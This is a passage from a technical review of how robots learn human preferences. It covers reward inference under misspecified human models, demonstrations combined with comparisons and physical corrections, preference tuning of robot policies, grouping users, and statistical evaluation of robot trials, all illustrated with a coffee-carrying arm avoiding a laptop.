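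Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the learner needs some assumption about which behaviour reflects a person's values, and that it cannot get this assumption from the behaviour. They do not conclude that learning what people want is impossible, and people do it every day. Brown and colleagues cite the theorem as a reason to collect information beyond demonstrations, but rankings also help only if the robot assumes something, namely that people give higher ranks to what they want more. Likewise, a robot can use a statement such as "I wish I hadn't done that" only after someone decides that it counts as evidence of a mistake.

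### How much a modest assumption buys

Very modest assumptions can rule out the most extreme cases. For example, a designer who requires the rationality parameter to be positive excludes a person who always does the opposite of what she wants. This assumption is uncontroversial, and most of the field makes it without comment. Whether such modest assumptions are enough depends on how wrong the robot's conclusions are when people behave roughly, but not exactly, as the designer assumes.

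Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, tried to learn the demonstrator's planner from data, using either some tasks with known rewards or an assumption that the demonstrator was close to optimal. With simulated demonstrators, learning the planner could give better results than assuming the wrong bias. But the learned planner was approximate, and using it instead of an exact planner worsened the results by more than the added flexibility improved them.

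Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how far a person can depart from the standard models before a robot draws a false conclusion. The limit depends on what the robot needs to learn. Suppose the robot assumes she follows the exponential rule. If it only needs the best policy for the environment where it watched her, she can choose in almost any way, as long as her most frequent action in each situation is the best one. If it needs to know how she would rank all possible policies, she must follow the rule almost exactly, although the robot doesn't have to know her rationality parameter.

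In the coffee task, suppose the laptop penalty is 1.6, so that the detour scores −1.5, the direct route −2.6 and the long route round the edge of the desk −3.0. The person takes the detour on 60% of trips, the long route on 30% and the direct route on 10%. She takes the long route more often than the direct one out of habit. A robot using the exponential rule correctly infers that the detour is best, but wrongly infers that the long route is better than the direct one. The mistake does no harm while the detour is open, but if someone blocks it with a monitor, the robot will choose the long route over the better direct one.

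Skalse and Abate also proved that none of the standard models is safe against a wrong discount factor or a wrong belief about what actions do. Suppose a person takes a short cut that saves one point now and causes two points of damage ten steps later. She discounts by 0.9 a step, so the damage counts as $2\times0.9^{10}\approx0.70$ to her, less than the point she saves. A robot that assumes a discount factor of 0.99 will infer that the damage is worth at most $1/0.99^{10}\approx1.11$ points. If it later finds a short cut that saves 1.5 points and does the same damage immediately, it will take it, though the person would not. In a second paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate concluded that even very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

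This example also raises Armstrong and Mindermann's problem again. Her choices don't show whether her impatience is a bias that she would like the robot to correct or part of what she wants.

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2023) constructed small biases that cause arbitrarily large errors in the reward. But they also proved that, under certain conditions, the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model of the person, so a more accurate model lowers the limit on the reward error. The main condition is that the logarithm of the probability of the person's behaviour, as a function of the reward weights, curves down sharply from a single peak, so that weights far from the right ones fit clearly worse. Experiments with simulated demonstrators and with data from people supported the theory.

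The coffee arithmetic shows when such a condition is likely to hold. With two routes and a rationality parameter of 2, a person who takes the detour with probability $q$ has a laptop penalty of

$$w=0.5+\tfrac12\ln\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

If she takes the detour 90% of the time, the estimated penalty is 1.60, and a bias that raised the rate to 91% would increase the estimate only to 1.66. If she takes it 99% of the time, the estimate is 2.80, and a bias that raised the rate to 99.9% would increase it to 3.95. The second bias changes her behaviour slightly less than the first but shifts the estimate about twenty times as far. When someone nearly always does the same thing, many penalties fit almost equally well, and the curvature that Hong, Bhatia and Dragan require nearly disappears. Strong preferences produce this kind of behaviour, so their strength is especially hard to infer with an imperfect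 model of the person.

These results suggest that modest assumptions are enough when a robot repeats a familiar task in a familiar place, provided that people usually do what is best for them there. They give much weaker support for using the inferred reward in a new setting, which was the main reason for inferring a reward. They also do not refute Armstrong and Mindermann, because each guarantee depends on a stated assumption about how people's wants produce their actions.

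### Norms and behaviour

In *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) objected to using inverse reinforcement learning to give machines ethical standards. They argued that much of what people do follows norms, and that behaviour does not reveal when a norm is behind it. An employee may steer her coffee around a laptop because she would be sorry to damage it or because the office has a rule against drinks near equipment. Her movement is the same in both cases, but they differ in what she would do if she were in a hurry, whether she would criticise a colleague who carried a drink over the laptop, and whether she would owe anyone an apology for doing so herself.

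Many norms also depend on the past. A person who borrows a mug should wash it before putting it back. A reward that scores only the present situation cannot express this, because a dirty mug on the shelf looks the same whoever used it. Arnold and colleagues also stressed that ethical judgement involves what someone could have done instead, which no recording contains. They recommended a hybrid system that represents some norms explicitly and learns other things from data.

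A designer can partly answer the objection by adding a record of the past to the description of the situation, such as who last used each mug, so that an ordinary reward can penalise putting it back dirty. Two of the critics, Kasenberg and Scheutz, proposed a different approach in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2017). Their method infers rules from demonstrations and expresses them in a logical language with terms such as "always" and "until". A person can read such a rule and reject it, which is much harder with the weights of a neural network.

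Where people keep the norm, defenders of reward learning can also reasonably say that the robot does not need to know why people avoid the laptop, as long as it avoids the laptop too. This defence fails where people often break the norm. If fifteen of twenty employees carry their coffee over the equipment despite the office rule, a reward fitted to their behaviour will represent the rule as a weak preference at best, and inferring a rule in temporal logic will work no better. A person who knows the rule would see fifteen violations in the same recordings. With a hybrid system, the office manager can state the rule directly, and the robot can still learn from all twenty employees how to hold the cup.

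## Adding corrections, comparisons and questions

Most preferences have no written rule, and demonstrations leave many of them uncertain. A person can also push the robot's arm while it works, pick the better of two routes or answer a question. Each usually takes less effort than a full demonstration and can clarify something the demonstration left uncertain.

### Demonstrations first, comparisons second

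When the woman at the desk guides the arm round her laptop, she picks one route out of a huge number, so a single demonstration gives the robot a rough idea of everything she wants. But an arm with seven joints is hard to steer, and the details of her path may be accidents. A comparison is much easier to give, because she only has to watch two routes and name the better one. She also judges what the robot does rather than what she would do herself, which matters because many of the drivers in Basu and colleagues' simulator did not want a car to drive as they did. But a choice between two routes carries at most one bit of information, the amount in a single yes or no.

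*Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) introduced DemPref, a method that combines demonstrations with preference questions. The robot uses the person's demonstrations to assign a probability to every possible set of reward weights. It then generates pairs of trajectories, asks which she prefers, and updates the probabilities after each answer. In the full version, each question also includes her demonstration, and she ranks all three trajectories. If she likes a new one best, it replaces the demonstration in the next question. Each question therefore includes at least one sensible option, and because three trajectories can be ranked in six ways, an answer can carry up to 2.6 bits of information.

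Fifteen people used DemPref to train a real robot arm on a reaching task, which took each person about 30 minutes. They rated the robot as better at learning what they wanted than one trained by standard inverse reinforcement learning, and they preferred using DemPref. The study had no group that used comparisons alone, but in simulation DemPref learned more efficiently than a standard comparison-only method.

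In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) proved that the robot learns most efficiently if it collects all the demonstrations before asking its first question. The robot can choose better questions after watching the demonstrations, but the person chooses what to demonstrate, so demonstrations don't improve as the robot learns. Each question also places a burden on the person, such as the time it takes to answer, and the robot stops asking when the next answer is worth less than that burden. In simulations and two user studies with a robot arm, DemPref learned more efficiently than methods that used a single source or a different order, and people preferred it.

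### Every input as a choice

To combine a demonstration with a comparison, the robot needs a common way to interpret them. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed one formula for all kinds of feedback. The person chooses an option $c$ from a set $\mathcal{C}$, and a higher reward makes an option more probable:

$$P(c\mid R,\mathcal{C})=\frac{\exp\bigl(\beta\,\bar R(c)\bigr)}{\sum_{c'\in\mathcal{C}}\exp\bigl(\beta\,\bar R(c')\bigr)}.$$

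Here $\bar R(c)$ is the reward of the trajectory that option $c$ stands for, or the average reward if it could stand for several, and $\beta$ is the rationality parameter. Kinds of feedback differ mainly in the set of options.

| What she does | What she could have chosen | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Guides the arm along a route | Any route she could have shown | That route |
| Pushes the arm during the task | Any push, including none | The route the arm follows afterwards |
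| Picks the better of two routes | Either of the two | That route |

The rationality parameter can also change with the type of feedback. Palan and colleagues use one value for demonstrations and another for comparisons. In the coffee task, suppose the parameter is 0.5 when the woman steers the arm, because steering is hard, and 2 when she picks between two recordings. If goals A (keep the route short) and B (also avoid the laptop, at a penalty of 2 points) start out equally likely, steering the arm along the detour raises the probability of B to 0.61, while picking the detour from two recordings raises it to 0.78.

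A robot can draw a false conclusion from an honest answer if it assumes the wrong set of options. Suppose it gives B a probability of 0.78 and shows her two routes that both cross the laptop, with lengths 1.0 and 1.3. She picks the shorter one. Both goals predict that answer equally well, so the probability should stay at 0.78. If the robot stores her choice as a demonstration, it will infer that she rejected the detour, which it never offered her, and the probability will fall to 0.19.

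The same mistake can happen with a real demonstration. Suppose a lamp blocks the direct route, but the robot's model of the desk doesn't include the lamp. The woman can choose only between the detour and the long route round the edge, and she would be expected to take the detour under either goal. Because the robot doesn't know about the lamp, it infers that she turned down the direct route. One detour raises the probability of B from 0.50 to 0.78, and five raise it above 0.99, although none of them is evidence about the laptop. The robot can misread silence just as easily, since letting the arm pass over the laptop without pushing it is a choice only if she was watching.

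The formula's denominator accounts for the rejected options. It is hard to compute for a demonstration because nobody can list every possible route. Palan and colleagues leave it out of their formula for demonstrations and score only the route the person showed. If a coffee arm's features were raw length and passes over the laptop, this shortcut would favour weights that reward length, since every demonstration has some length. The comparisons would then have to correct the error, which they can do because they include the rejected route.

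### Choosing a question

With the probability of B at 0.78, the robot could ask the woman to choose between the detour, of length 1.5, and the long route, of length 3.0, both of which stay clear of the laptop. She would pick the detour about 95% of the time under either goal, so either answer would leave the probability at 0.78. If the robot instead asked her to choose between the direct route and the detour, picking the detour would raise the probability to 0.93 and picking the direct route would lower it to 0.19.

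Bıyık and colleagues choose questions by how much information the robot can expect from the answer. For a question $Q$ with answer $q$, a standard way to write this is

$$\text{expected information}=H(q\mid Q)-\mathbb{E}_{w}\bigl[H(q\mid w,Q)\bigr],$$

where $H$ measures uncertainty in bits and $w$ is the person's reward weights. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what she will say. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew her weights, which is high when she finds the options hard to tell apart. For the direct route against the detour, the expected information is $0.72-0.40=0.32$ bits. For the two clear routes, it is zero.

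The second term prevents questions that seem useful but that no person can answer. In an example from Bıyık and colleagues, a car has to learn how fast its passenger wants to merge into traffic, and it considers every speed from 20 to 30 miles an hour equally likely. Asking whether she would rather merge at 24.9 or 25.1 splits the range in half. The car is completely uncertain of the answer, but so is she, so the two terms nearly cancel.

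Palan and colleagues used an older rule, which picks the pair of trajectories whose less informative answer would rule out the most. With the exact choice formula, the expected amounts ruled out by the two answers always add up to 1, so the best possible score is one half, and a pair of identical trajectories achieves it. Palan and colleagues' program uses an approximation that gives identical trajectories a score of zero, but Bıyık and colleagues found that questions chosen by the older rule were still neither easy nor intuitive.

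Comparisons are especially good at measuring how strongly someone holds a preference. At the original desk, the woman would have to take 48 detours in a row before a penalty of 20 points for crossing the laptop became ten times as probable as a penalty of 2. Without anyone rearranging the desk, the robot could instead ask her to compare the direct route with a clear route of length 4.0. With a penalty of 20 she would almost certainly pick the clear route, and with a penalty of 2 she would pick it only 12% of the time. If she picks it, that single answer makes the larger penalty about eight times as probable as the smaller one.

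### Learning from a push

A person who sees the robot arm heading for her laptop will probably push it away before it can ask her anything. Robots have traditionally treated a push as a disturbance and returned to their original plan when it ended. *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, 2017) instead treated the push as evidence that the robot had the wrong goal.

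Their robot first works out the path that the push implies, by bending its planned path smoothly in the direction of the force. It then compares the features of the two paths and changes its reward weights in proportion to the difference:

$$w_{\text{new}}=w+\alpha\,\bigl(\Phi(\xi_{\text{corrected}})-\Phi(\xi_{\text{planned}})\bigr).$$

$\Phi(\xi)$ lists the feature totals of a path, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. The robot plans the rest of the task with the new weights, so the person shouldn't have to keep pushing.

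Suppose the coffee arm starts with a weight of −1 on length and 0 on passing over the laptop. It plans the direct route, and the woman pushes it onto the detour. The detour adds 0.5 to the length and removes one pass over the laptop. If $\alpha$ is 0.6, the weights become −0.7 for length and −0.6 for the laptop. The direct route now scores −1.3 and the detour −1.05, so the robot takes the detour from then on.

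The push has also made the robot less averse to long routes, though she probably wanted to change only one thing. People can rarely move a robot's arm so that only one feature changes. In a 2018 paper, *Learning from Physical Human Corrections, One Feature at a Time*, the same group therefore had the robot change only one weight after each push. In the coffee example, the weight on length would stay at −1 and the weight on the laptop would become −0.6. The detour would still score higher, at −1.5 against −1.6. This rule works badly when someone wants to change two things at once, such as the arm's height and its distance from her.

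### The moments before a correction

The update compares the path after the push with the path the robot had planned. It doesn't use the behaviour that led up to the push, even though that behaviour prompted the person to act. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, turned both the behaviour before the push and the path after it into comparisons. If the woman lets the arm travel halfway across the desk and then pushes it aside, its position just before the push was presumably worse than its position a moment earlier.

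Wang and Fitzgerald used 876 corrections from 120 people who supervised a robot arm as it picked up objects and put them down. The supervisors could stop the arm and guide it onto a better path. Neural networks learned to score moments of behaviour so that the scores agreed with one of four assumptions. In one test, the model predicted where on the table the robot was supposed to end up. Its error was the mismatch between its probabilities and a distribution centred on the right place, with 0 as a perfect match. In the other test, the model predicted how many seconds remained before the person stepped in.

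| Assumption behind the comparisons | Mismatch about the target | Error in predicting the intervention |
|---|---|---|
| The corrected path as a whole is better than the rest of the plan | 0.70 | 1.12 s |
| Each point on the corrected path is better than the matching point in the plan | 0.07 | 1.18 s |
| Behaviour gets steadily worse until the person steps in | 0.16 | 0.94 s |
| Behaviour improves to a peak and then gets worse | 0.24 | 1.11 s |

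These figures come from the stage when Wang and Fitzgerald were choosing between versions of each model. The corrected path was the best guide to what the person wanted, and the moments before the correction were the best guide to when she would act. A model that combined the second and third assumptions did well on both tests, but it wasn't significantly better than the best single assumption on either. It worked about as well on people whose corrections it hadn't been trained on.

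The tests covered a narrow kind of preference. The target was a position on the table, and training used the true positions, so the results give little evidence about preferences over how the arm gets there. Every attempt in the data ended in a correction, so the model was never tested on behaviour that nobody would interrupt. Wang and Fitzgerald also did not use the learned scores to control a robot. The assumption of steady decline would cause errors if a person reacted late. If the woman looks up only after the cup has passed the laptop, the model will learn that moving away from the laptop was the worst part.

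### Asking about a neglected feature

A robot can sometimes tell from the demonstrations alone that it should ask about a feature. A person who cares about a feature and pays attention to it will usually keep it fairly constant, while a feature she ignores will vary. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of a person who concentrates on keeping a coffee cup upright and moves it past her laptop at a different distance each time. The variation could mean that she doesn't care about the laptop, or that she cares but was too busy with the cup.

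Their model gives each feature its own rationality parameter:

$$P(\tau\mid\theta,\beta)\propto\exp\Bigl(\sum_i\beta_i\,\theta_i\,\phi_i(\tau)\Bigr).$$

Here $\phi_i(\tau)$ is the total of feature $i$ along trajectory $\tau$, $\theta_i$ is how much the person cares about that feature, and $\beta_i$ is how much attention she paid to it. Only the product $\beta_i\theta_i$ affects her behaviour. A person with a weight of 20 on the laptop feature who gave it a tenth of her attention would move the same way as a person with a weight of 2 who gave it her full attention, so more unguided demonstrations would not distinguish the two.

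The robot therefore looks for features that vary as much as they would if the demonstrator were ignoring them. It estimates this level of variation using simulated demonstrators who attend to some features and ignore others. It then names the feature, in a sentence such as "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and requests more demonstrations. When it learns from these, it gives the named feature a high rationality parameter in the new demonstrations and a low one in the old. In simulation, with ten initial demonstrations and up to five more, this generally recovered the person's reward faster than asking about features at random.

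Merker and colleagues then tested whether explanations helped twelve people teach a real robot arm to carry a mug. The robot asked for new demonstrations in three ways: with no guidance, after showing the path it would take, or after naming the feature it was unsure about. The researchers measured how much the new demonstrations changed the quality of the learned reward, on a scale from 0 to 1. It rose by 0.021 on average when the robot named the feature, but fell by 0.018 with no guidance and by 0.016 when the robot showed its path.

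The advantage is significant, but it comes mostly from how the robot used the demonstrations. The robot knew which feature people had been thinking about only in the explanation condition, so it applied the special weighting only there. Without that weighting, the result with explanations was −0.017, about the same as in the other conditions. When the researchers applied the weighting to all three conditions, the remaining differences were not significant. Explanations may still be useful because they give the robot a reason to assume which feature the person was focusing on. People who received one mostly reported emphasising the feature it named, whereas people who watched the robot's path often guessed wrongly what it had failed to understand.

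Participants rated their workload similarly in all conditions, so explanations did not make teaching feel easier. Five people preferred the explanation, five preferred seeing the robot's path and two preferred no guidance. One participant found it easier to make a small change to a path they could see than to plan a demonstration around an abstract worry. The study did not test the detection method on people, because the researchers chose the uncertain feature and the robot always named the right one. They had also told participants in advance to keep the mug away from electronics.

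A robot that looks for variation can also miss a neglected feature. If the woman always passes close to her laptop out of habit, the distance hardly varies, and the robot may conclude that she chose it carefully. The robot also won't ask about an unusual concern if a language model has already removed it from the list as something a typical person wouldn't care about.

### Changing the list of features in words

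A person can tell the robot when its list of features leaves out something she cares about. *Masked IRL* used her instructions to pick out the relevant numbers from a fixed description of the scene, which didn't help an owner worried about a sketchbook that the description left out. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) introduces FLEX, a method that lets her change the list. She says which features matter, and the robot learns from her demonstrations how much each one matters.

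Suppose she watches the arm and says, "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" A language model makes up to three changes to the robot's list of features. It adds distance to the laptop and writes the code to compute it. It then infers a wider purpose from her words and broadens the feature, for example to cover all electronic devices. Finally, it removes features that no longer seem relevant, such as distance to a wooden bowl. The robot estimates the weights for the new list from demonstrations and plans a new path.

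In a simple simulated grid, the researchers tested seven combinations of these changes, scoring the result from 0 for the worst possible path to 1 for the best. FLEX scored at least 0.99 on six of them and 0.91 on the other. A method that could only add features scored between 0.59 and 1.00. A language model that rewrote the whole list in one step was erratic. It scored 0.64 on the simplest case, which only required adding a feature, and 0.99 on a case that required two changes.

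The researchers also ran sequences of five corrections on a simulated arm, with different objects on the table each time. FLEX usually learned the intended preference after one or two corrections and kept it. The other methods got worse as corrections accumulated, because they picked up features that didn't matter or failed to broaden the ones that did. Twelve people then typed their own corrections while watching the simulated robot. They rated FLEX significantly better at performing the task, understanding what they meant and avoiding unintended consequences than the method that only added features. The researchers had assigned the preferences, such as keeping coffee away from electronics, so the participants weren't teaching the robot their own.

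That matters because the broadening step relies on what the language model considers common sense, which the paper acknowledges fails for personal or counterintuitive preferences. If the woman says, "Keep the coffee away from my sketchbook", the model might broaden the feature to everything made of paper, and the arm would detour round old newspapers. She could correct that with another sentence if she noticed. FLEX also ignores what her words reveal about the strength of a preference. When she says "stay even further away from the laptop", it treats the laptop as relevant but does not use the word "further".

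### Comparisons that no person makes

All the methods so far infer a reward, which is practical for a small set of features. Many large robot policies come straight from behaviour cloning and have no reward function to correct. Developers can still improve them with comparisons by preference tuning, which adjusts the policy directly. If $\tau^{+}$ is the preferred piece of behaviour and $\tau^{-}$ the rejected one, one common method minimises

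$$-\ln\sigma\Bigl(\alpha\Bigl[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\ln\frac{\pi(a_t^{+}\mid s_t^{+})}{\pi_0(a_t^{+}\mid s_t^{+})}-\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\ln\frac{\pi(a_t^{-}\mid s_t^{-})}{\pi_0(a_t^{-}\mid s_t^{-})}\Bigr]\Bigr),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the original policy, $\pi$ is the new one, and $\alpha$ controls how far the new policy may move from the original. Training makes the preferred actions more probable and the rejected ones less probable. RECAP also learns from good and bad attempts, but it labels each action instead of comparing pieces of behaviour.

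Asking people to compare attempts is slow and expensive, so Luu, Ton and colleagues (2026), in *Progress-Guided Preference Generation for Aligning Generative Control Policies*, have software make the comparisons. The trained policy first attempts the task many times. A program then matches the camera images from each attempt against those from a few expert demonstrations, and estimates how far the robot has got through the same stages in the same order. It scores each segment of an attempt by the progress made during it, so a segment that takes the robot from 30% to 55% of the task beats one that takes it from 60% to 70%. The program discards pairs with similar scores.

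In simulation, this raised success at putting a can in a bin from 42.7% to 89.3%, and at fitting a square nut over a rod from 39.3% to 72.0%. Luu and colleagues also tuned GR00T N1.7, the vision-language-action model trained partly on first-person video, using five demonstrations and 20 attempts for each of ten tasks. Its average success rate rose from 50.5% to 72.1%. Further training on only the demonstrations and the successful attempts gave 64.8%, even though that method used information about which attempts had succeeded. Neither approach taught the model to put two coffee pots on a stove, a task it had failed in all 20 attempts.

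The comparisons are automatic, but they still reflect people's judgement. The experts decided what a good attempt looks like, and the designers decided to judge behaviour by its progress through the experts' stages. The designers also chose which demonstrations to use as references, and in the main experiments they used the shortest ones. If fifteen of twenty operators carry the coffee straight over the laptop, the ten shortest recordings will all take that route. An attempt that goes around the laptop will look unlike any of them and will probably lose its comparisons, so tuning will make the robot less likely to avoid the laptop.

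The choice of image-recognition network also affects the comparisons. When Luu and colleagues replaced theirs with a more general one, success on the square-nut task fell from 72.0% to 42.7%. They also note that the method assumes fairly steady progress, so it may misjudge tasks in which the robot has to go back before continuing. For example, a robot could lose a comparison because it drew its arm back to let someone reach across the table.

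The robot's eventual owner has no part in any of this. She could take part without making comparisons if the developer let her replace the reference demonstrations with her own. Her recordings would then determine what counts as progress at her desk, though the program would copy her habits along with her preferences.

### When users disagree

A developer who does ask users for their judgement will get conflicting answers. A single reward function fitted to all of them may fit none of them well. Learning a separate one for each user requires a lot of feedback from every person, and for some products someone has to check every version before release. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that the United States regulates powered exoskeletons as medical devices, and that the software validation and risk analysis this requires would be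 very hard to do for thousands of individual policies.

One proposal is to train a small number of policies, each for a group of users with similar tastes. Users label short pieces of behaviour as good or bad. The algorithm provisionally assigns each user to a group, learns a reward function for each group from its members' labels, and then moves users to the group whose reward best explains their labels. It repeats the last two steps until it reaches a set stopping point. Each user's labels also slightly influence the other groups' rewards, so that a group with only two or three members doesn't end up with a reward fitted to their mistakes. Finally, the algorithm trains one policy for each group.

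Suppose that in the office with twenty employees, fifteen have goal A and five have goal B. If the robot always takes the direct route, the fifteen get −1.0 each and the five get −3.0 each, for an average of −1.5. If it always takes the detour, everyone gets −1.5. With a separate policy for each group, the average rises to −1.125.

An average can hide a badly off minority, so Kim and colleagues also measured the average result for the worst-off 30% of users and the geometric mean, which falls when results are unequal. In the office, two single policies tie on the overall average, but the six people who make up the worst-off 30% average −2.67 if the robot always takes the direct route and −1.5 if it always takes the detour.

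The experiments used four simulated walking and running robots, with thirty simulated users for each. Each user had personal weights on three qualities, such as steady posture and energy efficiency, and labelled 50 or 100 pieces of behaviour. With accurate labels, three or five group policies did better on all three measures than either a single shared policy or a separate policy for each user. The pattern largely held when the researchers altered 16% or 28% of the labels. Separate policies did badly because each had so few labels to learn from, and Kim and colleagues accept that such policies may have the advantage when data are plentiful. They leave tests with real people and physical robots to future work.

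The simulated users' scores all lay on a common scale from 0 to 1, so they could be averaged. Real users' satisfaction has no such scale, so someone has to decide how one employee's worry about a laptop compares with another's impatience for coffee. The company that runs the robots also decides how many groups there are, and a person with rare tastes will end up in the closest group, even if it suits her poorly.

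Separate policies also work best when each person has her own robot, as with an exoskeleton. In the office, one robot serves everyone, and it may be carrying an impatient employee's coffee over a careful colleague's laptop. Even if both have given clear feedback and the algorithm has put each in the right group, the robot still needs a rule for whose preference applies. That depends on who owns the laptop, which neither of their reward functions includes.

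## Testing whether the robot learned the right preferences

Before an office lets a robot carry coffee among its employees' laptops, someone should check whether the robot finishes the task, whether it does so in the way people want, and whether it still does so in situations where the demonstrations don't determine the right behavior. Success rate, the usual measure in robotics, covers only the first of these, so a robot that carries every cup straight over a laptop without spilling has a success rate of 100%.

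### Does the robot finish the task?

Trials on a real robot are slow, because a person has to put everything back in place after each attempt. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, put the feasible number at 10 to 60 for each setting. Numbers this small leave a lot of uncertainty. The best result in Cowling's ball-and-basket study was 37 successes in 40 attempts, or 92.5%. To show how far the real success rate might be from an observed rate $\hat p$ in $n$ attempts, he used the Wilson interval:

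$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

For 37 successes in 40 attempts, the 95% confidence interval ($z=1.96$) for the robot's success rate is 80% to 97%. The robot might fail anywhere from one attempt in thirty to one in five. The interval applies only to attempts like those in the test. It does not account for a different desk or for random variation between training runs.

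Small trials are even less informative about rare faults. Suppose the coffee arm makes 40 trips without passing over the laptop. An arm that crosses the laptop on 7% of trips would still have about a 5% chance of doing that. To rule out a rate of one crossing in a thousand with the same confidence, the office would need about 3,000 trips without a crossing.

Comparing two policies is harder, because both success rates are uncertain. The usual statistical tests require a researcher to fix the number of attempts in advance and run the test once. If she gets an unclear result, adds ten attempts and tests again, she raises her risk of a false finding. In simulations, Snyder and colleagues confirmed that repeating a standard test this way produces too many false findings.

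Their own method, STEP, lets her look at the results after every pair of attempts. She first chooses a maximum number of attempts and an acceptable risk of wrongly declaring one policy better. The program spreads that risk evenly over the attempts, so a 5% risk over 500 attempts allows an extra 0.01 percentage points each time. Before the trials begin, it works out which combinations of successes would justify stopping at each stage. The table shows its results on real robots.

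| Comparison | Success rates | Attempts on each side before a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Folding a towel, after less or more training | 56% and 92% | 19–23 |
| Cleaning a spill, with unfamiliar or familiar objects | 28% and 80% | 8–13 |
| Putting a carrot on a plate, with distracting objects present more or less often | 59% and 68% | No decision after 100 |
| Putting a carrot on a plate, with two different vision-language-action models | 68% and 76% | No decision after 100 |

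The number of attempts in the first two rows depends on the maximum the researchers set. For the last two rows, Snyder and colleagues calculated that a reliable decision would take a maximum of about 500 attempts on each side, if the observed rates were accurate. That is roughly ten times what robotics researchers normally run, so many published improvements of eight or nine percentage points could be due to chance. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends this kind of testing to graded scores, which can reduce the number of attempts needed because a graded score provides more information than a yes or no.

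### Blind trials and outside testers

A tester who knows which policy is running may favour it without meaning to. A team at Toyota Research Institute took unusual care to prevent this in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025). They trained policies on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, adapted them to particular tasks, and compared them with policies trained from scratch on a single task. They ran 1,800 attempts on real robots, 50 for each combination of task, policy and condition.

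The people running the robots did not know which policy was in control. They tried every policy on one arrangement of objects, in random order, before moving to the next arrangement. They restored each arrangement by matching the live camera picture to an image of it. After each attempt, they answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether the robot had grasped the apple or dropped it. Other people rechecked about 27% of nearly 2,700 attempts, including some from earlier rounds, and disagreed with the recorded success or failure in 2.31% of cases. Cowling, who scored his own trials and knew which model was running, found that 2.0% of his entries did not match the recordings.

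The adapted policies generally did better than the single-task ones. On one real task, laying a breakfast table, an adapted policy did better with 15% of the demonstrations than a single-task policy did with all of them. The difference was clearest in unfamiliar conditions, so testing only in familiar ones would have missed much of it. Among 16 simulated tasks from the original training, the adapted policies were significantly better on three under normal conditions and on ten when the team changed the conditions.

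The trials also revealed a fault that would not be visible in an average. In a simulated task of turning a cup upside down, the adapted policy never left its starting position in 89 of 200 attempts under normal conditions. The team did not see this behaviour after changing the conditions, so success in a harder setting does not guarantee success in an easier one.

The Toyota team tested its own models, as Physical Intelligence did with π0.7. *RoboArena* (2025) describes an alternative in which a network of outside evaluators choose their own tasks and surroundings. Each evaluator runs two policies without knowing which is which and says which she preferred. A program combines these judgements into a ranking. According to *RoboColosseum* (2026), evaluators at seven academic institutions made 612 comparisons, and the resulting ranking agreed better with an exhaustive set of tests than a ranking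 from conventional testing at one site did.

This gives developers less control over the result, but it also makes the result harder to explain. The evaluators all used the same type of robot arm but chose their own tasks, so nobody could easily change one factor at a time. A single ranking also combines the answers of people who may value different things, such as a faster attempt or a more careful one.

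### Does it work in the manner people want?

Two policies can succeed about equally often but move very differently. In a box-packing task in *RoboEval* (2025), π0.5 succeeded in 54% of attempts and ACT in 48%, a difference well within each figure's uncertainty of 14 percentage points. But ACT moved the robot's hand 1.7 metres on average, compared with 4.6 metres for π0.5. ACT's movements were also about four times smoother, as measured by jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes.

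Most people would probably prefer the shorter, smoother movement for packing a box. But for carrying coffee, a score based on path length would penalize the detour, which is 50% longer than the direct route. Someone therefore also has to choose a standard for how the robot should move in each task. Safety rankings vary with the task too. *RoboEval* found three or four different models in first place on measures such as slips and collisions.

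Researchers have tried several ways of judging a robot's performance. *Shades of Success* (2026) describes one method that trains a critic on yes-or-no labels of whether a robot met handwritten criteria, and another that combines experts' grades, rankings and measurements of movement. It proposes a graded score for the geometric precision with which a robot handles objects, which would require no handwritten criteria or human labels. Such a score would help to judge how neatly a robot places a cup on a coaster, but it would not show whether the owner wanted the robot to use a coaster.

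If the designer can state a rule, such as "never carry coffee over a laptop", she can count the attempts in which the robot succeeds without breaking it. *MANIGUARD* (2026) calls these attempts, as a share of all attempts, the safe-success rate. Suppose the arm delivers the cup in 80 of 100 attempts but carries it over the laptop in 30 of those 80. Its success rate is 80%, and its safe-success rate is 50%.

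Counting only violations would create another problem, because a robot that never moves breaks no rules. *MANIGUARD* therefore separates out the attempts in which the robot never touches an object relevant to the task. If the arm never touches the cup in 40 of 100 attempts and crosses the laptop in 30 of the other 60, it breaks the rule in half of those 60. Without this separation, policies like Cowling's SmolVLA models, which froze in almost half their attempts, would have looked very safe.

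Training can also improve success and manner by different amounts. With Hong and colleagues' method, a robot arm followed the requested style in 37 of 40 trials, which gives an interval of 80% to 97%, the same as for Cowling's best success rate. With ordinary fine-tuning, it followed the style in 21 of 40 trials, which gives an interval of 37% to 67%. That range includes 50%, the rate for a robot that ignores the request. In their simulations, measuring success alone would have shown almost no difference between the two methods.

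### Asking users and bystanders

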